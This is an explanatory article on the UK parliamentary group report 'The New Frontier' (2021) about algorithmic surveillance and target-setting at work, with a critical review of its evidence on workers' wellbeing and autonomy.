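# "The New Frontier: Artificial Intelligence at Work": what a UK parliamentary group found in 2021

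## The inquiry and its conclusions

*The New Frontier* (2021), by the APPG on the Future of Work, reports on how British employers use artificial intelligence and related software to watch, direct and assess their workers. An APPG, or All-Party Parliamentary Group, is an informal group of MPs and members of the House of Lords who share an interest in a subject. The group investigated AI and surveillance at work from May to July 2021 and published its conclusions that November. It found that the software had spread well beyond the gig economy (short jobs found through apps, such as driving for Uber). It also found that constant monitoring and automated targets were associated with harm to workers' wellbeing, and that the law had not kept up with these changes. The group asked the government for a new law, the Accountability for Algorithms Act.

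### The group and its research partner

Any MP or peer may join an APPG. Under the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), which still applied in 2021, a group needed at least four officers, including one from the governing party and one from the main opposition. Its chair had to be an MP, though a peer could serve as co-chair. Under the same rules, APPGs are not official parliamentary bodies and must avoid any confusion with select committees, the formal committees that scrutinise the government. King's College London's *All Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) and researchers* explains that a select committee can summon witnesses and request documents, and that the government has to answer its reports, whereas the government does not have to answer an APPG.

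Every publication by an all-party parliamentary group must carry a notice that neither House, nor any committee of either House, has approved it, and *The New Frontier* does. Its findings are the views of the group's members. The group could not compel an employer or a software company to give evidence.

The group registered on 2 November 2020 with two chairs, David Davis (Conservative) and Clive Lewis (Labour). Its vice-chairs came from the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, according to *IFOW announced as Strategic Research Partner to All Party Parliamentary Group* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2020). Lord Jim Knight, a Labour peer, began as a vice-chair and a year later signed the introduction to *The New Frontier* as one of three chairs.

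The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), an independent think tank founded by the economist Christopher Pissarides, the technologist Naomi Climer and the employment barrister Anna Thomas, was the APPG's secretariat and research partner. It helped to research and write the report. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust supported the inquiry. Parallel Parliament's *Future of Work APPG*, a copy of the group's entry in the official register, lists the secretariat as a benefit in kind from November 2020 to November 2021 and shows no direct payments. It also names Abigail Gilbert, IFOW's head of research, as the group's public contact.

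None of this was irregular, since outside secretariats are common and the group disclosed its own. The House of Commons Committee on Standards' *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) warned that commercial firms and hostile foreign states could buy improper influence through APPGs, but it declined to ban outside secretariats. A milder point from King's College London does apply here, which is that a group's policy aims are likely to match those of the organisation that runs it, and that organisation's research is likely to be the most readily available evidence. IFOW's research prompted this inquiry, IFOW staff organised it, and IFOW helped to write up the results. *The New Frontier* is therefore poor independent confirmation of IFOW's earlier conclusions, even where both are right.

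IFOW is still the group's secretariat. Its current page, *APPG on the Future of Work*, lists Lord Knight and Andrew Pakes MP as co-chairs. Pakes gave evidence to the inquiry in 2021, when he was research director of the trade union Prospect.

### Why the inquiry took place in 2021

The group heard evidence on 18 May, 8 June and 13 July 2021. Its opening session dealt with workers' own experience of the technology, and the June session was to examine the law, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *APPG for the Future of Work launch inquiry* (2021). The July witnesses included Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the government's AI Council. (The endnotes to *The New Frontier* date most of the legal testimony to 18 May. That is probably a slip, since none of the lawyers appears on the panel that IFOW announced for that day.)

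According to the group, public concern and a recent study prompted the inquiry. Concern had grown as the pandemic sent people to work from home and employers looked for ways to supervise them there. The study, *The Amazonian Era* (2021) by the Institute for the Future of Work, argued that the working methods of the gig economy had moved into essential services. The institute published it on 13 May, five days before the first session, and Davis and Lewis cited its findings in *The Times* when they launched the inquiry.

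In September 2021 the government published a National AI Strategy and planned to follow it with a white paper on regulation in early 2022. The APPG wrote its report to contribute to this next phase of policy. It welcomed the strategy's attention to governance but criticised it for promising to protect "fundamental values" without naming any, and for barely mentioning the automation of work.

Ministers were also considering whether to loosen data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone, and its safeguards include review by a person. In June 2021 a government taskforce recommended scrapping those safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *New law needed to rein in AI-powered workplace surveillance* (2021). The government put the idea to a public consultation on 10 September.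 Other proposals in the consultation would have ended the requirement for organisations to do data protection impact assessments and made it harder for people to learn how others use their data, according to the Public Law Project's *Data the wrong direction* (2021).

The APPG published its report on 11 November (Institute for the Future of Work, *MPs call on the government to urgently regulate use of AI*, 2021), eight days before the consultation closed. The group asked for new rights and also warned, in an endnote, that some existing ones were "at risk". The consultation received 2,924 responses, according to the UK government's *Data: a new direction* (2022), and the Law Gazette reported that the vast majority of respondents on the point had opposed the removal of Article 22. The government dropped the plan and said it would instead recast the article as a right to specific safeguards.

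### "Algorithmic systems"

Despite its title, *The New Frontier* mostly uses the term "algorithmic systems" rather than "artificial intelligence". The APPG on the Future of Work gave two reasons. It is often impossible, and not always useful, to separate AI from other software that makes significant decisions. Software also seldom affects work by itself, because people choose what it measures and frequently act on what it produces. The term therefore covers both systems that decide alone and systems that only inform a manager's decision.

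Suppose a warehouse uses a program to work out how many items each worker picks per hour, rank the workers, and send the ranking to a supervisor, who disciplines those at the bottom. Those workers can't see whether the program uses machine learning or simple division, or whether the supervisor studies each case or approves the list without reading it. A law that applied only to "AI", or only to decisions made without a human, could fail to cover this system at all.

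Because the term covers shift-planning tools, keystroke loggers and programs that sift job applications, it is hard to say how common each one is or which of them causes the harm, and the APPG did not try to separate them.

### What the group found

The group found "a marked increase" in the use of AI at work. It said that systems for surveillance and management in particular had spread during the pandemic, though many of the changes had begun earlier. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford, told the inquiry that the growth was "explosive" and had reached universities and professional services firms. The group relied on witnesses for its finding about the pandemic and gave no count of employers or systems. A survey that came just too late for the report also suggests an increase. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of most British trade unions, found that 60% of workers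 reported some surveillance or monitoring in 2021, up from 53% in 2020. But that figure covers monitoring in general, which need not involve an algorithm.

The group also thought public debate had been too narrow. Before the pandemic, people had mostly worried that machines would replace workers, and during it they worried about employers spying on them at home. The group adopted IFOW's scheme, which lists six effects that technology can have on a job. Technology can take over a task, help someone do it better, let them do it from somewhere else, pass it to the customer, create new tasks, or pack more tasks into the same hours. The last of these worried the group most.

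The group believed AI could make work better if employers and developers set out to use it that way, but said its effects on the quality of work were "rarely appreciated or prioritised" when firms designed or introduced these systems. The case for legislation depends on the claim that these choices affect the quality of jobs. If the technology led to bad jobs however it was designed or used, a duty to think about its design would achieve little.

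The group wrote that monitoring and target-setting technologies "are associated with pronounced negative impacts on mental and physical wellbeing" because workers are under the "extreme pressure" of being managed and assessed from moment to moment. "Associated with" is a weaker claim than "cause", although the group's explanation is plainly causal. The group added that harm extended across every principle in the Good Work Charter, IFOW's ten-point list of what makes work good, from fair pay to autonomy.

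The group said that harm was economy-wide but that key workers in essential services had been "hit particularly hard". The support for this is thin, consisting of Gilbert's testimony, which drew on *The Amazonian Era*, which Gilbert co-wrote.

The group found that workers did not know how employers used their personal data to make decisions about them, and that they had few ways to contest a decision or obtain redress. It treated this as a harm in its own right and called it "a core source of anxiety". The lawyer Emma Wright pointed out to the inquiry that a worker who does not know what data an employer holds can hardly correct a decision based on it. The group also found that employers rarely consulted staff before introducing a system, even when it could affect pay or wellbeing. Workers had little trust in AI to make or support decisions about them, and even less confidence that anyone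 would hold its designers and users to account.

Finally, the group concluded that the law had not kept up with the technology. The problems fell between data protection, employment and equality law, each of which covered only part of them. The group also said that the existing approach to regulation obscured the harms, but it was still optimistic that Parliament could change this approach.

### What the group recommended

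The first of the five recommendations was an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which was meant to include most of the others. Its main provision would require employers and developers, public and private, to assess an algorithmic system's likely effects on work and workers before anyone used it, disclose the assessment, act on it, and repeat the process for as long as the system ran. Second, the group wanted individual workers to have rights to a full explanation of the systems that affect them, involvement in designing and using those systems, flexible working, disconnection outside working hours, and reasonable notice of shifts. Third, it wanted unions and specialist charities to be able to exercise some of these rights on workers' behalf, and it wanted public money for the TUC to train workers in AI. Fourth, it wanted the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the regulators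 for data protection, competition and communications coordinate their work, to have enforcement powers to certify systems, impose terms on their use or suspend them. Fifth, it wanted the principles of good work to guide the National AI Strategy, alongside a separate government strategy on automation.

Frances O'Grady, then general secretary of the TUC, welcomed the right to disconnect and the right to clear information about AI decisions, Computer Weekly reported. *Artificial Intelligence at Work and "people first" AI Regulation*, from the law firm CMS, was more guarded. It agreed that openness about how AI reaches decisions could be good practice, but warned that employers might accidentally disclose confidential information, that staff might misread what they received, and that whistleblowing claims could rise. Software developers had raised a related objection, that a full explanation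 would expose their intellectual property and teach workers to game the system. In response, the APPG proposed giving workers a plain account and regulators the sensitive detail on request. This deals reasonably well with trade secrets but does less to prevent gaming, because the group also wanted workers to know the metrics by which software judges them, and they could then aim for those metrics.

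The inquiry's central proposal was an Accountability for Algorithms Act. IFOW's Equality Task Force had proposed one in its final report, *Mind the Gap*, in 2020, before the APPG heard its first witness.

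## How monitoring and target-setting change work

The APPG took its account of how software changes a job largely from *The Amazonian Era*, an IFOW study by Abigail Gilbert and Anna Thomas. The study describes monitoring and target-setting as parts of a single process, the "human data cycle". An employer records what workers do, sets standards from the records, and uses rewards or penalties to hold workers to those standards. Workers change how they work in response, and the employer records the results.

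### The human data cycle

IFOW's cases of recording at work include sensors in supermarket tills and a camera on a delivery driver. Supervisors watched workers long before these devices existed, but a supervisor can watch only a few people at once and forgets most of what happened. A machine can log every task, which lets an employer compare workers minute by minute.

The employer then turns the log into a standard, such as the number of minutes a repair should take or the number of items a worker should pick in an hour. Someone has to choose how to calculate that standard. The average time, the time that nine workers in ten can manage and the fastest time on record all come from the same data, but they lead to very different working days. The APPG on the Future of Work added that algorithmic systems group people by shared data to predict and shape what they will do next. A worker's target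 may therefore depend partly on how other people behave.

The employer may reward workers who beat the standard with a bonus or better shifts, and warn or dismiss those who miss it. Much of the effect may come before any reward or penalty, because people tend to hurry when they know a machine is timing them. The system logs their faster times, and the employer can then set a tighter standard.

### An engineer's schedule

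One of IFOW's cases concerns an engineer whose employer times each task. The engineer's schedule follows the fastest times on record, and the engineer has to log 95% of working time. (IFOW drew its cases from interviews and gave the workers pseudonyms, so an outsider can't check them against an employer's records.)

Suppose four visits for the same repair took 38, 42, 50 and 55 minutes. The average is a little over 46 minutes, so a schedule that allowed 46 would be about right over a week. A schedule based on the fastest visit would allow 38. An engineer of average speed would fall about eight minutes behind on each job, and more than an hour over a day of eight jobs.

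The schedule can also get tighter but never looser, because it is based on the fastest time, which can only fall. If the next repair takes 35 minutes, the allowance drops to 35, but if a rusted part makes it take 90, the allowance doesn't change. The fastest time may come from an unusually easy job or from an engineer who skipped a check. Engineers who rush to finish early risk making the next schedule harder, perhaps for colleagues too.

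Logging 95% of an eight-hour shift leaves the engineer 24 minutes for everything else, which is not much time to recover from a bad job or help a colleague with one. The logging rule also gives the employer more data for setting the next round of standards, so the engineer helps to tighten the schedule by obeying it.

Firms that send engineers to customers need to know roughly how long repairs take, and timing them is a reasonable way to find out. The pressure comes from treating the fastest time as normal and logging almost the whole day. An employer could change both practices and keep the software.

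### Targets in the warehouse

IFOW's researchers also visited an Amazon warehouse, where they heard of work rates of 100% and 120%, and of a warning at 80%. If 100% meant, for example, 300 items an hour, a worker at 120% would handle 360, and a worker at 80% would handle 240, or one every 15 seconds, and get a warning.

The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how the 100% is set. If it is a fixed number that managers have tested, a worker at 80% is slow by that test. If it is the typical pace of everyone on the shift, a worker who keeps the same speed will get closer to a warning as colleagues get faster.

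James Bloodworth, a journalist who worked undercover in low-paid jobs for the book *Hired* (2018), told the APPG on the Future of Work that managers gave workers productivity targets and said these reflected the speed of other people. Workers could lose their jobs for missing the targets. They had "no oversight of the algorithm itself" and could not find out whether anybody had really reached those speeds, though Bloodworth did not claim that the targets were false. His account is one person's experience, and it was at least three years old when the inquiry heard it.

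### More work in the same hours

Of technology's effects on work, the APPG worried most about the packing of more tasks into the same hours, as happened to the engineer and the warehouse workers. The engineer still does the same repairs but has less time for each. IFOW calls this work intensification, one of six effects in a scheme that also includes substitution, augmentation, telepresence, transference and creation.

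The APPG on the Future of Work defined intensification as technology scheduling denser work, "leading to negative impacts on the worker". The definitions of the other five effects don't include harm. This is awkward because an inquiry ought to find out whether denser work harms people. For example, software that shortened an engineer's drive between customers could fit an extra repair into the day without making the day any harder.

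Employers gain from these systems. *Engineered Precarities* (2026), a study of data work and content moderation by Germany's development agency, GIZ, draws on more than 35 expert interviews. It lists lower labour costs among the possible benefits to business, and harsh discipline, intrusive monitoring, uncertainty and strain among the possible harms to workers. The benefits and harms therefore often fall on different people, and an employer that looks only at its own accounts may see no problem.

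Workers could gain as well. About half the members of the shopworkers' union USDAW who answered an IFOW survey thought more consultation would produce systems better suited to their own needs as well as the firm's, which suggests they saw some use in the technology. Gilbert told the inquiry that systems introduced without regard to workers' needs might be reducing productivity. But none of the ten witnesses the APPG thanked ran a warehouse, a supermarket or a delivery fleet, or sold the software used to supervise their staff. The group never heard an employer explain what the targets were for, or what happened to safety, waste or customer service after they were introduced.

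### The Good Work Charter

The APPG used *The Good Work Charter* (2018), by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), to describe what was wrong with jobs like these. The charter sets out ten principles in a sentence each: access, fair pay, fair conditions, equality, dignity, autonomy, wellbeing, support, participation and learning. "Support" means access to people and institutions that can represent a worker's interests, "participation" means a part in deciding and improving working conditions, and "learning" covers lifelong learning and career guidance. IFOW offered the list to governments, engineers, employers and investors to help them think about new technology.

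The Charter grew out of the Future of Work Commission (2017), which Tom Watson, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, convened in 2016. The Commission described itself as independent of the party. According to *The Future of Good Work* (Thomas, 2019), an article written with IFOW's co-chair Naomi Climer, the political philosopher Michael Sandel drew up the Commission's principles for good work. Sandel held that good work should be open to everyone and promote dignity, autonomy and security. The Charter adopted access, dignity and autonomy as principles but not security, although targets get much of their force from the threat of job loss.

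Experts from several disciplines began the drafting using the Delphi method, in which people answer questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The Institute for the Future of Work then developed the text through three evidence reviews, workshops, a public dialogue and a call for evidence. The Health Foundation's *The role of good work in an inclusive economy* describes the foundation's support for this work, which aimed partly to promote the connection between good work and healthy living.

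The APPG wrote that the Charter incorporates rights from two treaties, the Council of Europe's European Social Charter and the United Nations' International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The Institute for the Future of Work's *The Good Work Charter Toolkit* matches each principle to particular articles, some much more closely than others. Wellbeing is well supported, since Article 7 of the Covenant covers safe and healthy working conditions, Article 12 covers physical and mental health, and the European treaty has similar provisions.

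The treaty articles that the toolkit cites offer little support for autonomy at work. Article 1 of the Covenant concerns the self-determination of peoples, and Article 2 sets out the general duties of states. The European articles cover the right to work, the right to organise and vocational guidance. None of these gives workers control over the pace or method of a task. For dignity, the toolkit cites Article 26 of the revised European Social Charter of 1996, which directly concerns dignity at work, but notes that the UK signed the revised treaty without ratifying it.

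### Autonomy, dignity and wellbeing

The human data cycle can reduce workers' control over their schedule, their methods and what counts as good work. The engineer lost control over the schedule within the day, and other workers lose control over which days they work. The APPG on the Future of Work heard that people whose shifts come from an algorithmic system feel permanently "on call", because instructions can reach their own phones at the last minute. Gilbert said that women were cancelling care responsibilities to respond. Employers often called this flexible working, though it mostly gave flexibility to the employer.

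Workers' loss of control over how they do the job is less obvious. If the schedule leaves no time for a slow, careful repair, nobody has to forbid the engineer to do one. Gilbert gave the example of workers who had stopped talking to one another to keep up the best pace. No rule against talking is necessary, because a conversation takes time and that time is recorded.

Control over the criteria used to judge work may matter most. An engineer who stays an extra ten minutes to explain a fault to a customer has arguably done a better job, but a record of task times will show only that the job took longer. Whoever chooses the measure decides which parts of the job count, and the worker may not know what the measure is.

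The Institute for the Future of Work defines autonomy more broadly than this, as independence in decisions about one's life and future, including informed choice and a private life. Researchers on job quality usually mean something narrower. For instance, a working group convened by the Carnegie UK Trust and the Royal Society of Arts proposed measuring how much control people have over the way they do their job (Dobbins, 2022, *Good work*, House of Commons Library briefing). The narrower definition fits the engineer's case better and is easier to use in a survey.

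Dignity is harder to define. IFOW's toolkit describes it as a right to respect that protects a person's psychological, moral and physical integrity, and cites a Council of Europe committee's concern about systems that treat people as exchangeable. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told the APPG that workers' dignity was "under assault". Many people work to targets without feeling degraded. The complaint is stronger when a worker is judged only by a percentage, nobody asks why they had a slow hour, and they could lose their job because of a number that nobody will explain. An employer could address that complaint by having a manager listen to the worker before acting, even if the target stayed the same.

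The APPG blamed the harm to wellbeing on the pressure of constant assessment. Intensification adds physical risk, since a faster pace leaves less time to rest and to do a task safely. Uncertainty adds mental strain, because workers who do not know what the system measures can never be sure they have done enough. GIZ also found uncertainty and strain under algorithmic management among people who label data and moderate content at computers, so the pattern is probably not limited to warehouses. Limits on working hours do little about any of this, because intensification changes the work done within those hours without lengthening them.

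Monitoring and targets also affect the principles of equality and access to work. A standard that follows the fastest workers will exclude some disabled people, and Gilbert told the inquiry that disabled workers were resigning or losing their jobs because they could not meet such standards. Fair pay is affected too, because workers who do more tasks for the same hourly wage earn less per task. Workers who no longer talk to each other will find it harder to organise, which affects the principle of support, and the APPG heard that the worst abuses were in workplaces that unions had been unable to enter. *The New Frontier* contains no example of monitoring that damages learning, although the group wrote that harm spans all ten principles.

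### The Charter as a measure of harm

The Charter helped the APPG describe what had gone wrong with the engineer's job itself. Someone concerned only with privacy might find little to object to if the employer collected only task times, kept them secure and told everyone about them. Someone worried only about job losses would find even less, because the engineer still has a job. The Charter also helped the group connect problems that specialists might treat separately, such as a shift announced by phone, the childcare a worker cancels because of it, and the stress that follows.

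The Charter's principles are also fairly conventional. Dobbins found no single agreed definition of good work but some emerging agreement in the UK on its main dimensions, including pay, training, working conditions and collective representation, and the Charter covers most of them.

The Charter, however, has no principle on work intensity, which Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, treats as a separate dimension of job quality. Intensification therefore has to be considered under wellbeing, autonomy or fair conditions. The Charter also has no measures. The Carnegie group proposed 18, including anxiety or depression caused by work, whereas the Charter says only that work "should promote" wellbeing. Logging 95% of the day seems to breach the principle of autonomy, but the Charter doesn't indicate whether logging 60% would.

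The ten principles also have no weights, so they don't show whether a job has become better or worse when one improves and another declines. The Institute for the Future of Work calls them interdependent and expects an improvement in one to help the others, which is often true. But if an employer paid a generous bonus to everyone who worked at 120%, pay would rise and wellbeing might well fall.

The Charter is IFOW's own list of principles, and IFOW had already used it to organise part of *The Amazonian Era* when the APPG found harm under every heading. A researcher who sorts evidence under ten headings will usually find something to put under each, so the breadth of that finding partly reflects the method. IFOW's web page for the Charter now quotes *The New Frontier* as an endorsement, although IFOW helped to write that report. Helen Mountfield, who gave the inquiry legal evidence, had co-chaired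 the Commission that produced the Charter. None of this makes the principles wrong, and people with no connection to IFOW have praised them, including Philip Alston when he was the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty.

Even a better list would not bind anyone. *Employment Charters*, from the Democracy Collaborative, an American organisation that promotes worker and community ownership, calls such charters "ultimately, unenforceable" unless unions, public policy or official guidance support them. An employer could sign the Good Work Charter without changing the engineer's schedule.

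## How strong the evidence on wellbeing and autonomy is

The Good Work Charter sets out what work ought to be like, but the APPG needed evidence from workplaces to show that monitoring and targets were making work worse. Most of its evidence was testimony and opinion surveys. These support its finding that workers do not know how employers use their data, but give much weaker support to its finding about mental and physical wellbeing. Research from outside the inquiry suggests that monitored workers are, on average, slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied with their jobs, though the difference varies a great deal between workplaces.

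### The witnesses

The APPG on the Future of Work thanked ten witnesses, three of whom had formal roles at IFOW. Abigail Gilbert was its head of research, Anne-Marie Imafidon was a trustee, and Helen Mountfield had chaired its Equality Task Force. Andrew Pakes worked for Prospect and Mary Towers for the TUC. The other five were the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, the journalist James Bloodworth, the ethicist David Leslie, the lawyer Emma Wright, and Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the AI Council and sat on the board of the trade association techUK.

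The group heard no employer explain its own monitoring and quoted nobody who thought the harm was exaggerated. It said its evidence came partly from business, but Goldstaub, probably the witness closest to the technology industry, did not defend monitoring and wanted controls to stop technology from damaging privacy and widening poverty gaps.

The endnotes credit most of the findings about workers' experience to Gilbert and Towers, who drew on research by their own organisations. The endnote for the claim that workplaces without unions commonly hold no consultation cites only Bloodworth, a journalist. He could report what happened where he had worked undercover, but he had little basis for knowing what was common elsewhere. Union officials hear from far more workers than a journalist does, though they probably hear most from those with a complaint.

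### The shopworkers' survey

Gilbert's testimony relied on *The Amazonian Era*, for which IFOW held interviews and focus groups, visited a site, reviewed 30 software products and surveyed members of USDAW. The interviews are good evidence of how a target can change someone's day, as it did for the engineer, but they can't show how many people are affected this way. The product review can't show how widely the software's features are used, because a firm may buy software and never turn on the feature that ranks its staff.

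The remaining evidence is a survey that IFOW ran with USDAW between August and October 2020. Members rated how confident they were that they knew how their employer used their data, if it did, to assess them or predict their performance. Of the 974 who answered, 67% were "not at all confident". In the same survey, 55% expected technology to make staff wellbeing worse and 48% had little or no say over their hours.

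The 974 respondents were not a random sample of British workers, so the 67% is less certain than the usual margin of error for a sample that size, about three percentage points, would suggest. They all belonged to one union, USDAW, whose members work largely in shops and distribution, and members who answer a survey about technology may feel more strongly about it than those who ignore it. Even so, 67% is high enough that this kind of ignorance is probably common among shopworkers. But the question began with "if", so the answers don't show how many of their employers used data to judge performance at all.

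The 55% figure measures what people expected. Workers may fear a system that turns out to be harmless, or welcome one that later wears them down, so only measuring their health before and after it is introduced would show its effect. The 48% figure comes closer to measuring autonomy, but shopworkers had little say over their rotas long before employers used software to set them, so it may not reflect an effect of the software.

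Several charts in *The Amazonian Era* also seem to have their 2017 and 2020 labels swapped, because the labels don't match the text or the sample sizes. Anyone who took a trend from those charts alone could get its direction backwards.

Neither this survey nor the polling that the APPG quoted compared monitored workers with similar unmonitored workers. Suppose 40% of staff in a closely monitored supermarket reported high stress in the autumn of 2020. They were also serving the public in a pandemic, often for low pay, so perhaps 35% of staff in a shop without the software would have reported the same. The software might then account for five of the 40 percentage points, or for none if the monitored shop was busier. A retailer that installed a system in some branches a year before others could make a much better comparison.

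### The endnotes

The APPG's central claim about wellbeing, that monitoring and target-setting are "associated with pronounced negative impacts", has no endnote. The previous sentence refers to "a growing body of evidence" of harm to the quality of work "across the country", and its endnote lists four works. Zane Muller wrote in an American law journal about harm to Uber's workers. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and two co-authors classified algorithmic harms and made proposals for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Alex Wood's working paper for the European Commission's research centre covered how algorithmic management affects working conditions, and Adrián Todolí-Signes wrote about the occupational risks of work managed by AI. None of the four titles mentions Britain, and the APPG quoted no figure from any of the works.

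The APPG also pointed to research "from the IFOW and others" showing that good work correlates with good health, though the endnote lists only IFOW's *Good Work Monitor*. The correlation supports the claim about monitoring only if monitoring also makes jobs worse, which is the point at issue. Good health may also explain part of the correlation, since healthy people find it easier to get good jobs. When the group later wrote that algorithmic systems were harming good work under every principle, it cited *The Amazonian Era* and a paper that IFOW and two partners had not yet published.

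One endnote does not match its claim. The group wrote that employers are often unaware of what data they collect and why. It cited an American report that fewer than a third of chief executives who gathered extensive data on their staff felt that their companies used it responsibly. An executive could know exactly what the company collects and still doubt that the data is used responsibly.

### The TUC's polls

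The APPG's best evidence on consultation was a poll by the TUC and the research firm BritainThinks, in which only 31% of workers agreed that their workplace consulted staff before introducing new technology. The group gave no sample size. The remaining 69% may include people who did not know, so the poll doesn't show that two-thirds of workplaces fail to consult. But if most workers cannot say that their workplace consulted staff, any consultation was probably not very thorough.

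BritainThinks ran another online poll for the TUC in December 2021, of 2,209 workers in England and Wales. The share reporting some monitoring had risen by seven percentage points in a year. According to the TUC's *Workers say no to increased surveillance since COVID-19*, monitoring of staff devices rose from 20% to 24% and monitoring of phone calls from 11% to 14%. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two points, so the overall rise is unlikely to be chance if the 2020 poll was of similar size. Some of the rise could still come from workers noticing existing monitoring after a year of news stories about it.

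Reports of monitoring were most common in financial services (74%), followed by wholesale and retail (73%) and utilities (73%). This fits the APPG's view that the technology had spread well beyond the gig economy. These figures don't support the claim that key workers suffered most, because bank staff reported monitoring about as often as shop staff, and the poll did not measure how monitoring affected either group.

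The same poll found large differences in monitoring between groups of workers. In written evidence to Parliament in 2023, the Trades Union Congress reported that 33% of Black, Asian and minority ethnic workers said their employer monitored all their activities, compared with 19% of white workers. The figure was 39% for people with a severe disability or condition and 21% for people with no disability. These gaps may partly reflect the jobs people do, and the TUC's evidence did not separate the effect of job from that of ethnicity or disability. The gaps matter even if jobs explain part of them, because these workers still face more monitoring.

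The poll also asked for opinions. Of those polled, 82% supported a legal requirement to consult staff before introducing monitoring, and 72% agreed that letting technology make decisions about staff could lead to more unfairness unless the law controlled it carefully. People can easily agree that something "could" happen, so the 72% figure is weak evidence of how much unfair treatment there was.

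### Monitoring, satisfaction and stress

Occupational psychologists have made the comparison the inquiry lacked. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 63 studies covering 70 separate samples. They registered their main hypotheses and methods beforehand, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. They left out studies that measured only how people felt about monitoring, such as whether they felt it invaded their privacy.

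They expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship. The table shows the average correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Studies | Job satisfaction | Stress | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Laboratory | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.04) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.04) |
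| Field | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.23) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| With targets | −0.25 (−0.41 to −0.08) | 0.04 (−0.17 to 0.25) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.06) |
| Without targets | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.11) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| With feedback | −0.31 (−0.40 to −0.22) | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.33) | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.11) |
| Without feedback | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.06) | −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.11) | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) |

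A correlation of 0.11 is small. If equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers were ranked by stress and split into two halves, about 54% of the monitored workers would fall in the more stressed half, compared with 46% of the unmonitored workers. Across millions of workers, that difference would affect a lot of people, but "pronounced" is a strong word for it.

Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between monitoring and stress varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the correlations follow a bell curve around the average of 0.11, most lie between −0.24 and 0.46, and monitoring goes with less stress in roughly a quarter of settings. This variation fits the APPG's belief that the outcome depends on how employers design and use a system, but it fits less well with the group's description of the harm as economy-wide.

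Differences between the laboratory and field studies make it hard to tell whether monitoring causes stress. Almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, in which researchers decided who would be monitored, and on average they found no effect on stress. But they were often brief and artificial. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, with no job at stake. The field studies took place in real jobs and found more stress among monitored workers, but nearly all of them compared people whose employers had already chosen whether to monitor them. Many took place in call centres, where the work is highly standardised and may be stressful with or without monitoring. Together, the studies suggest that monitoring probably causes some stress when a worker's livelihood depends on the results, but the field correlation of 0.16 may include stress from other features of the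 job.

### Targets and feedback

The APPG was chiefly worried about monitoring combined with targets. Where workers had performance targets, monitoring went with clearly lower job satisfaction, at −0.25. Without targets the correlation was −0.08, which is compatible with no effect, although the confidence intervals overlap. For stress there was no clear relationship either way. (Neither stress figure comes near the overall 0.11, presumably because Siegel and colleagues could not sort every study by whether its workers had targets.)

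Feedback made a much bigger difference. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system told workers how they were doing, and about zero when it did not. In the imaginary group of workers above, a correlation of 0.27 would put about 61% of the monitored workers in the more stressed half. This is the closest the pooled research comes to what the APPG called "constant, real-time micro-management", and the best statistical support for the APPG's explanation of the harm. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison as a test, so it needs repeating.

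Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and only four took place in the UK, compared with 40 in the United States. Most of the workers in them probably never worked under software that set their pace from other people's records, as in the human data cycle, and the effects of such software could be larger than these averages. Siegel and colleagues also did not study injuries or long-term illness, so their results have little bearing on the "physical" half of the APPG's claim about wellbeing.

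### What employers get from monitoring

Employers mostly justify monitoring as a way to maintain or improve performance. Siegel and colleagues expected to find that it did, but the average correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01. Monitored staff also showed slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting the firm's resources, with a correlation of 0.09. Monitoring might cause this by making staff resentful, or employers might watch most closely where staff already misbehave.

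Other research is more favourable to monitoring. Carroll (2006) pooled studies of monitoring used to give workers feedback and found that it was associated with better performance. Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a specific target. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China twice. Monitoring meant to develop staff and monitoring meant to prevent misconduct were both associated with better performance, and workers' confidence in their own ability seemed to partly explain the link. The survey can't rule out that better-run firms simply do more monitoring, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that monitoring always demoralises people.

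Monitoring may also motivate people in the kind of work that worried the APPG. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, a review of earlier research, describes mixed evidence on motivation, with the most consistent benefits in simple and repetitive tasks. Picking items in a warehouse is a task of this kind. The review also found that monitored employees were less satisfied with their jobs. Monitoring may therefore make the same person work harder and like the job less.

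The case that monitoring improves performance looks strongest for feedback, but Siegel and colleagues put the gain there at only 0.05, which is compatible with no gain at all, and they also found the most stress there. This suggests that the gain isn't worth the stress. Employers may have good reasons to monitor for theft or accidents that these figures don't capture, but the research gives less support than they might expect for monitoring to get more work out of people.

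### Control over the work

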